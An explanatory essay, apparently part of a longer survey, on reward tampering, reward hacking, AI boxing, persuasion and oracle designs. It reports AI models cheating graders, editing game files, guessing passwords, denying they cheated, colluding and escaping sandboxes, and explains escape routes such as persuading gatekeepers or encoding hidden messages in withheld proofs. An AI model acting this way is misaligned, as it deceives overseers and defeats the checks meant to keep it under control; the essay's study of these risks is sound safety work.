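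Everitt and colleagues' remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of the states is corrupt. Suppose the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. This must be true, because the agent could get the same false report in both states only if both were corrupt. An ordinary agent sees only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. Either could be false, so three of the four pairs of true rewards remain possible.

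More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a report received in one state known to be safe, or from reports received in more than $2q$ states, because the majority must be correct. With three corrupt states, reports from seven states are enough. The reports might come from careful human evaluations, from watching an expert, or even from stories about what people value. For example, while the robot is safely in the laboratory, someone can tell it that standing in the shower is worth nothing.

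The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and affects only a few places. A faulty sensor fits this assumption quite well, but a mistaken human doesn't. If the person giving the evaluations has the same blind spot everywhere, all seven reports will contain the same error. Demski adds that an agent whose judges are somewhere else may try to manipulate them there, much as the reporter that imitates a human learns to say what people would believe.

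Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the most general version of this point in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent has to infer what they liked. It could infer that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". For example, a screen might display a score while a camera reads it to the agent. The agent's experience would fit both the theory that the number on the screen matters and the theory that the number the camera sees matters. The agent could find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, but an agent that tried this would be close to wireheading.

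To get from this ambiguity to an agent that takes over its reward, their argument needs an agent that

- forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do;
- plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands what it could gain by learning more;
- has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended;
- can test the rival explanations cheaply;
- has a wide enough range of actions for interference to be possible;
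- can beat weaker opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, when winning is possible at all.

Cohen and colleagues fear an outcome worse than a useless machine. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports their conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The agent would keep taking resources because a reward already at its maximum can always be made a little more secure. But every item on the list is open to question, and the one about bias has caused the longest argument.

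### Does training produce agents that want reward?

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, thinks that a trained agent usually doesn't seize its own reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and is not "the optimization target" of the trained agent. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. The robot's computations at those moments probably concern rubbish and bins, so the presses strengthen those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realise that it could press the button itself. By then its aim is to get rubbish into bins, and it has a reason to avoid the button because pressing it would train that aim away.

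Turner also disputes the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that seek it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to maximise their number of descendants. He excludes AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, so his argument doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's results. He denies that we can learn much about trained networks from them.

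He has since conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because some of the text they were trained on discusses rewards and graders. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts.

A reply on LessWrong, *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, agrees that trained agents need not care about reward but argues that they could still wirehead. An agent might care about a particular memory register or transistor, and the training algorithm would still favour it if altering that part produced a high reward reading. A commenter pointed out that training can strengthen only behaviour that actually occurs. If no version of the agent ever tries to alter the register, the reward it would have received has no effect. The question is then what agents happen to try during training, rather than what goals they have.

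The dispute continues over which training methods make reward an agent's optimization target. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern, contrary to Turner, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter.

Demski thinks much of the disagreement comes from misreading a counterexample as a prediction. He says the claim about wireheading, in which an agent seizes its own reward signal, is that "reinforcement signals cannot possibly rule out wireheaders." But readers of the literature could easily conclude that researchers expect reward-trained agents to wirehead. A plan that depended on agents wireheading would be about as hopeless as one that depended on their not wireheading. The half-baked ideas thread's plan to make the reward signal easy to seize fails for this reason.

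Turner answered him with a case in which a network is trained to imitate people, then rewarded for approaching a diamond but not other objects. If the first few updates teach the network to act on its concept of a diamond, it may never develop goals about the training process. He wanted researchers to find out when this happens, perhaps by looking inside the network before and after the rewards, instead of concluding that basic reinforcement learning can't work. Demski worried that a large enough network might already contain a part that models the training process and aims for reward, and that feedback would strengthen this part along with everything else. He said that a good reason to think such parts are more complex than honest ones, and therefore less favoured by training, would nearly solve the problem. Turner replied that the worry, if sound, would rule out every possible way of scoring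 a network.

Demski is right that the counterexample stands, and it applies to every method that relies on feedback alone. But because the possibility is always present, it can't show how often agents would seize their own reward. Turner's demand for experiments was the better advice on that question.

Researchers have now run some of those experiments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that produce the right output for the wrong reason. They instil opposing beliefs about what the grader prefers and measure how far the model's behaviour follows them. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on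 the study, concluded that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. A model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86%, against 33% for the original model.

This counts against the strong version of Turner's claim, at least for language models. It doesn't show that reward is their only or final aim, since a model might follow the grader to achieve something else. Reward can also go wrong when a model has no such aim. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention them, OpenAI used the resulting answers to train further models, and several ended up fixated on creatures. That reward was corrupted in exactly Everitt and colleagues'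 sense, but it produced an interest in creatures rather than in reward itself.

### How often models cheat, and how

Measured rates of reward hacking run from zero to at least 95%, and much of the spread comes from how strongly a test encourages cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, with the two Claude agents highest at 76.1% and 69.4%. Different model versions may explain part of the reversal, but neither benchmark gives a general rate at which Claude cheats.

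Models cheat at some of the highest rates when a task is impossible. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, and in 88% of its runs it hacked the game, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that all three commercial coding agents it studied cheated, far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine problems were ambiguous. Across a wider set of models, it found no significant trend in cheating over time.

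Models that cheat don't always admit it, and asking them not to cheat doesn't always help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. In one test that MIRI describes, cheating rose from 80% to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, responded better. It cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

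The newest comparison suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which found cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Those are tests of finished models, but training matters more for the theory because that is when a reward can shape the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in a large family of coding tasks, the model improperly obtained answers or hidden tests and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of training episodes. Earlier Claude models had done so in 0.12% to 0.44%. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks it shared with other recent models, every model made them in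 roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. The gap between all attempts and rewarded attempts is reassuring only as long as the safeguards keep up with the model.

They didn't keep up everywhere. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens, and all of its production models tried to get past them in every run. On new computer tasks designed to reveal other tricks from training, such as searching for answer files, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time. The model also often reasoned about a grader that nobody had mentioned, and did so in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. But the share of episodes with this reasoning hardly rose as training continued, and Anthropic thinks most of them didn't involve cheating.

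Under the strict definition in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an agent wireheads when it rewrites the code of its reward function. The survey separately covers manipulating the reward function's input and influencing the people whose feedback trains it. Most of the cheating above fits none of these three categories. A model that finds the answer key, for example, doesn't change the scoring. Editing the chess board is closer to manipulating an input, and Gray Swan does count tampering with the scorer. But Gray Swan's overall rate also includes cases such as an agent that had to free up disk space and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using.

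Another difference is that a finished model usually receives no reward from a test, so even one that rewrites the test's scoring code hasn't taken over the signal that trained it. None of these measurements shows a frontier model taking over that signal. Self-assessment may be the most likely way for a model to do so. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use models' judgements of their own work in training, which gives the models potential control over their reward. In experiments with deliberately flawed training tasks, including some that allowed reward tampering and self-evaluation, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit the flaws.

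### What designers changed

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that isolating and encrypting the reward system won't work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way round these defences. It looks instead for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. To do this it uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions, through whatever they affect, to the quantity the agent maximises. If the reward function lies on such a path, the agent may have a reason to change it. The designer has to remove that path while keeping the one that runs through the work the agent is meant to do.

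Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call one way of doing this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Write $\Theta_k$ for the settings of the reward function at a future step $k$, and $\Theta_t$ for its settings now. An ordinary agent and the redesigned one compare plans by

$$\sum_k R(S_k;\Theta_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

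respectively. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a diamond and loses 1 for delivering a rock, and can flip the setting for rocks by standing on a certain tile. There are one diamond and nine rocks. Delivering just the diamond scores 1 by either sum. Flipping the setting and delivering everything scores 10 by the ordinary sum, but by the redesigned one it scores $1 - 9 = -8$, so the robot stays off the tile. This is the cleaning robot's change of values in a more precise form. It has a price, because an agent that judges the future by today's reward function may also have a reason to stop its owners from improving that function tomorrow.

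When people's feedback shapes the reward, the paper's other approach is to aim the agent at something it can't influence, such as what its users wanted all along, and have it treat their feedback only as evidence of what they wanted. The paper found at least one principle against each kind of tampering. It did not try to solve the separate problem of a reward that measures the wrong thing, which accounts for the boat in the lagoon and much of the cheating in today's models.

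Decoupled feedback came directly from the work on corrupted rewards. In that work, Everitt and colleagues also found that quantilizers may cope better than maximisers when far more states have accurate high rewards than corrupt ones. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about quantilizers, and about agents that look only a short way ahead, imitate people or avoid risk.

Anthropic audited all of its training environments for computer tasks, found that around half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it, and withdrew those from future runs until it could improve them. It had checked new environments for loopholes before using them, but the older models it used for the checks weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. It now gives its testing models much more computing time to look for ways to cheat.

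## What did plans to seal an AI off from the world teach?

Boxing an AI allows for the possibility that its training has gone wrong. It limits what the AI can reach without changing its goals, so in principle it should work even on an agent that would seize control of its own reward.

Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of the plan in a short 2002 dialogue. One speaker suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, able to affect the outside world only through a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI much smarter than a human would convince them to let it out.

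Closing the channel would deal with this objection, but then nobody would learn anything from the AI, and the result would be an incinerator plan. A useful box therefore needs an opening and someone who reads what comes out and acts on it. That reader is part of the system, although the plan treats them as a guard outside it, so the box is only as reliable as the reader's judgement. The plan for guarding the diamond had the same weakness, because it relied on people to rate footage that might fool them.

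A sealed-off AI may not need to ask to be released. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that people might build a technology the AI had designed and miss a danger hidden in it, or come to depend on the AI so heavily that they wouldn't dare turn it off.

### Three wins in five games

The first speaker in the dialogue insists that he could always just say no. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself, with the other player as gatekeeper. They would type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper if he failed to get out. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Those two games had no agreed rules except the minimum time and secrecy, and he wrote a fuller set afterwards:

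- The AI player may use any argument, including lies, but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason, or for none, but has to keep talking.
- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and it works.
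- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Yudkowsky pretended to be a boxed AI in five games and persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three. This refutes the claim that nobody would ever open the box, but it's very weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the five players had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, and they weren't a random sample. After the second game, Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them.

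Some differences between the game and a real box could also make escape easier in the game, and others could make it harder. A gatekeeper with $10 at stake may give in more easily than one who thinks the world is at stake, and a real gatekeeper could walk away or ask a colleague. But a real AI might argue better than Yudkowsky, and it could use the tricks that his rules forbid.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics couldn't read the winning argument and say that it wouldn't have worked on them. This was a reasonable guard against overconfidence, but it hid most of what people could have learned from the failures. When an attacker reads a password file, the system's designer can find the assumption that failed, but nobody outside these games knows whether the gatekeepers yielded to a good argument, to tiredness or to curiosity about what would happen next. Yudkowsky himself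 called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A trusted third party could have read the logs and reported whether the result was likely to carry over to a real box. Hal Finney, a reader, suggested that gatekeepers first answer questions in public so that others could see how firm they were.

Later games add little evidence. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, while *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a defeat. People probably write up surprising games more often than games in which the gatekeeper keeps refusing.

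### How far chatbots change minds

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on thousands of people, usually on political topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes per conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

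Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicted that a boxed AI would work out each person's weaknesses and find the right argument for them. The small effect counts somewhat against that prediction, although the prediction concerned a far more capable system. Facts, or claims that looked like facts, mattered more than tailoring. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

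Until recently, it was unclear whether models persuade better than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found no overall difference, but five of them used models from the GPT-3 or GPT-4 generations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate. That comparison favours the chatbots, because the human appeared only in a 30-to-60-second video and couldn't reply.

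Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a fairer contest in which people and models argued in live text chats on the same platform, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

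One of their experiments, which bears directly on boxing, made the models write at human speed and keep their messages to about 50 words, instead of nearly 300 written almost instantly. The models then lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, probably because they fitted about 12 checkable claims into a conversation instead of 37, and people were poor at noticing when such claims were false. This is good evidence that narrowing the channel to a gatekeeper, an old idea, makes today's models less persuasive, though they still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did.

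These results don't measure how likely a gatekeeper is to open the box. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and nobody had asked them to resist. Moving someone ten points on a policy question is also very different from getting them to do the one thing their job forbids. A gatekeeper who has been warned may be even harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

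Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections months away, but it would be less reassuring about a sealed-off AI, because a gatekeeper persuaded for only a minute may do something they can't undo.

### Bunkers, resets and random checks

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the available defences in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* summarises the analysis. Developers could physically confine the AI by putting it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, giving it no moving parts to control, surrounding it with explosives and burying everything in a concrete bunker. The analysis favours simple barriers over sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced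 electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs.

Besides limiting what the AI may answer, developers could reset it after each run, which would prevent some long-term plans from forming. They could also run it on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer, so that if it escaped one, it would still be inside the other. Restricting what the AI learns about the world comes last in the paper's ranking, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions people ask it.

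Developers can also try to catch the AI misbehaving. They might leave something tempting somewhere the AI has been told not to go, and see whether it goes there. This could catch a weak system early in its development, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap. Or they might ask several AIs that can't communicate the same question, hoping that a lie would be exposed unless they all happened to tell the same one.

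The paper has more confidence in random checks. Developers would ask only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, wait for the AI's answers, then choose a thousand at random and check them thoroughly. If all thousand are right, an error rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, because

$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

The paper treats this as a good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, however many questions people ask. That is true for ordinary mistakes, but suppose the AI answers a million questions and lies only once, where a lie would most help its plans. A thousand random checks would have only a 0.1% chance of finding that lie. Random testing failed for the same reason against the attacker who understood the program.

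The paper concludes that developers should always use the physical measures, but that these can't make such an AI safe by themselves. It still argues that boxing is worth pursuing, partly because people with opposed values could agree that a boxed AI should stay put and answer accurately. It also defends studying plans that fail, because "a list of approaches to avoid is invaluable". One judgement that has aged badly is that further work on restricting an AI's capabilities would bring only minor gains, because people probably already had a good idea of how to do it.

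### A proof that perfect containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to settle mathematically whether an AI can be contained in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagined a checker, $\text{Harm}(R,D)$, that always finishes and always answers correctly whether running program $R$ on input $D$ will harm people. Containment would then be easy, because a control program could run whatever the checker approved and block the rest.

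To show that nobody can write this checker, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program $T$ and input $I$, and does two things:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where this can't affect anyone.
2. If that run ever finishes, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when $T$ eventually stops:

$$\text{Harm}\big(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)\big)=\text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

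A perfect checker could use this to work out, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist. Computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof shows. The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program, but leaves open checking one particular program or a restricted family of them. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already verify restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. People may want to build a system like that, but this is still an assumption about the design, and someone who wants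 a safe system can choose a different design.

Their definition of containment matters even more. It requires the control program to stop everything harmful and allow everything else. Without the second requirement, containment is possible, because a one-line control program that blocks everything never lets a harmful program run. This is the incinerator plan again, and it is useful here because it shows that the impossibility proof depends on the second requirement.

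A more practical checker would allow a program only if it found a proof that the program was safe. It would reject some harmless programs, perhaps most, but it would never allow a harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people would have to accept some small rate of error, but they don't distinguish between allowing a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one.

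The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used as an illustration, has since shown that specific cases can be settled even though the general problem is undecidable. A busy beaver is a very small program that does as much as possible for its size before stopping, and no general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) then settled that size completely by determining whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts, with a proof checked by computer. But these programs were tiny, and the previous size had been settled more than 40 years earlier, so the result offers little hope of checking a large neural network in the same way.

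Another common reply is that real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state of a given machine. But in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that even on finite hardware, no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and within a practical amount of time. The proof doesn't apply to a checker that may reject safe programs, because such a checker isn't complete.

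Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest avoiding the problem by building AIs from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring them always to stop. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary finished model. Their approach still needs a precise statement of what people value, just as Alfonseca and colleagues assume a precise statement of harm. Such a statement would be especially hard to write for a boxed AI, because whether a paragraph of text does harm depends on what its reader does next.

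### The boxes people actually built

Most of the early debate was about whether a box could contain an AI, and less was about whether developers would want to keep one there. A model that can search the web, run code and work with a customer's files is more commercially valuable than one that can only type answers, so companies gave their models internet access and tools without the models having to persuade a gatekeeper to let them out.

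Developers still routinely box models by training and testing them in sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted access to files and networks. Sandboxes sometimes fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing on their ability to exploit vulnerable software had broken out of the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

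These models got out through the infrastructure around the test, so the case is much more like an ordinary security failure than like Yudkowsky's game. Under his rules, only the gatekeeper could let the AI out, and the gatekeeper had to pay attention for two hours. Real developers weren't always watching. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had colluded to cheat on cybersecurity tests, swapping ideas on a message board the models had set up. That September, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) described an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

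Headlines about escapes can mislead, however. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts that year's reports into four kinds, including badly configured tests, a controlled study, and models that broke through their containment. He says the weak point was the infrastructure in every kind except the controlled study. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had treated infrastructure as the part of the problem that people already understood. A software sandbox is much weaker than a concrete bunker, but developers use one because a model needs access to some files and networks to do the work they want from it.

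## What did machines that only answer questions, or whose answers are destroyed, teach?

An oracle is appealing because it only gives answers, so people decide what to do and can ignore a stupid recommendation. Its designers also hope it will have no goal except answering, which confining a machine can't ensure.

Like a boxed AI, though, an oracle still affects the world through the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows this with a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle chooses among many possible outputs, at least one of which would lead people to release it, and being released earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle able to find that output will choose it, even if its box is otherwise perfect.

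An oracle with no goal of escaping can still cause trouble, because some predictions make themselves true. Suppose everyone trusts an oracle and asks it whether a bank will fail this month. If it says yes, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it says no, they don't, and the bank survives. Either answer would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a pure predictor could, in effect, choose between such self-fulfilling predictions. It adds that an oracle with the goal of long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable.

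In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why Yudkowsky's institute had paid so little attention to what he called tool AI, a close relative of the oracle. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that people can judge a route because they know what they want from one and can easily understand the result. A much larger plan would have more consequences than anyone could read about. The tool would have to select which ones to report, and selecting well would require an accurate model of what people care about, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

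### Down to one bit

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI and Bob keeps finding ways round them. Bob first objects that an oracle is only as safe as its makers' ability to give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to define precisely. Alice says this must still be easier than building a genie, an AI that carries out commands in the world. Bob asks how much easier, because a genie might protect people from other dangerous AIs, and an oracle that is only 0.01% safer would not justify giving that up. An oracle that immediately wrote the code for a genie would be just as useful as the genie, but no easier to make safe.

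Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. When she decides not to tell it about humans, Bob says it may deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits each answer to a few bits. Bob objects that the machine could also send information through the timing of its answers, so she controls the timing too.

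Bob then asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice would ask the oracle which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. But if people rely entirely on that one-bit answer, an oracle with bad goals can do enormous harm by naming the policy more likely to end with a hostile AI in charge, perhaps one it expects to cooperate with.

Alice's last design lets the machine output only proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. The proofs must be in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A checker reads each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work. Yudkowsky and alexei describe a similar machine, the provability oracle, in *Relevant limited AI*. Its checker throws the proof away and runs on code the oracle has never seen.

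This bit is more trustworthy than the one about policies because the machine can't choose it freely. If the checker is sound, the machine can produce a 1 only when the theorem has a proof, so people can believe a 1 whatever the machine's goals are. They learn very little from a 0, because the machine may have withheld a proof. Withholding proofs also gives the machine some influence, which grows with use. Over a hundred provable theorems, it could produce any of $2^{100}$ patterns of successes and failures, enough to encode a 100-bit message.

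Bob still objects that the machine is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He thinks access to the machine would have advanced MIRI's work by a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Alice then proposes letting the machine suggest theorems. Bob objects that this would again give it a rich output channel, which it might use to slip a hidden flaw into the design of a future AI.

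### What counts as useless

Yudkowsky and alexei restate the dialogue's conclusion as the open problem of finding a task that would help prevent a catastrophe even if the AI doing it were limited strictly enough to be much safer. They say nobody has described a plan that would save the world if people could find out which theorems were provable. Building only provability oracles wouldn't work either, because people couldn't coordinate to stop everyone else from building other kinds of AI.

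Bob's standard would also count penicillin as useless. He concedes that the machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, which most people would call a triumph. His standard makes sense if one badly designed AI anywhere could cause a disaster, because then only something that deals with every such AI is enough. It makes much less sense if safety comes from many partial improvements by different people.

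The dialogue is more useful for showing where safety comes from. Alice's walls and simulations each left some other route open, and cutting the answer to a few bits didn't make it trustworthy. The design Bob accepted still had a narrow channel, but it also let people check the answer without trusting the machine. That suggests looking for more questions whose answers people can check this way.

### An oracle that earns its reward when nobody is reading

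Armstrong and O'Rourke start from an equally useless machine, an oracle that they switch off before anyone reads its answer. The oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, because nothing they do can benefit it, but it also has no reason to tell them the truth.

Their repair is the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only in a rare event $E$, when its answer stays hidden and an automated system scores it against what happens in the world. The rest of the time, it shuts down unrewarded before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

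$$R = I_E\, S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity the question is about, and $o$ is the oracle's answer. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the expected value of $F$. One such formula is $-(F-o)^2$. Because only hidden answers count, the oracle does best by answering

$$o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

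This is its best estimate of $F$ in a counterfactual world, one where nobody reads the estimate.

To see the difference this makes, take a company that would earn a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. In a test that Armstrong and O'Rourke ran, a published forecast changes the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for matching the actual result, does best by forecasting 10.5, because

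$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$$

and the forecast makes itself true. Now suppose that the answer stays hidden 1% of the time. A forecast of 6 has an expected reward of 0, the maximum under this scoring rule, while a forecast of 10.5 has

$$0.01 \times \big(-(6-10.5)^2\big) \approx -0.20$$

The other 99% of the time, someone reads the answer and the oracle gets no reward, regardless of what it wrote. An answer designed to persuade a reader to release the oracle therefore gets no reward when someone reads it, and scores poorly as a forecast when nobody does.

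The best answer would be the same if the chance of hiding an answer were one in a million, though the oracle would learn more slowly. Even at 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. At zero, the reward disappears and the design is the same as the useless machine.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies that followed these rules. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't. For example, it correctly learned that one company would make a profit of 6 if left alone, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The design removed the self-fulfilling prophecy but made the published forecasts wrong. That tradeoff is reasonable if readers want to know what would happen without the oracle, but poor if they want to know what will happen.

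### How the hidden answer can fail

The counterfactual oracle works only if it can't influence the automated scorer or the random draw that decides whether to hide an answer. People also have to find the correct answer themselves even when the oracle's answer is hidden. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works has a reason to answer well only if somebody will test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden.

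If the first oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle could predict that people will do this, and its answer would then describe a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. That world might contain the prophecies that the design was supposed to prevent.

Even a perfectly honest answer may be of little use. Armstrong's later competition, described in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. He warned that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it describes a world people don't live in. For instance, if a government normally relied on the oracle during epidemics, its forecasts would describe an epidemic managed without it.

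Accurate predictions of text can also be dangerous. Suppose people ask the oracle what a certain research paper will say next year, and in the world where its answer stays hidden, a hostile AI takes over and writes the paper. In the world where people see the answer, the oracle would then show them the hostile AI's message. This is speculative, because the hostile AI would have to spend effort on influencing a world other than its own, but the scoring rule does not prevent it.

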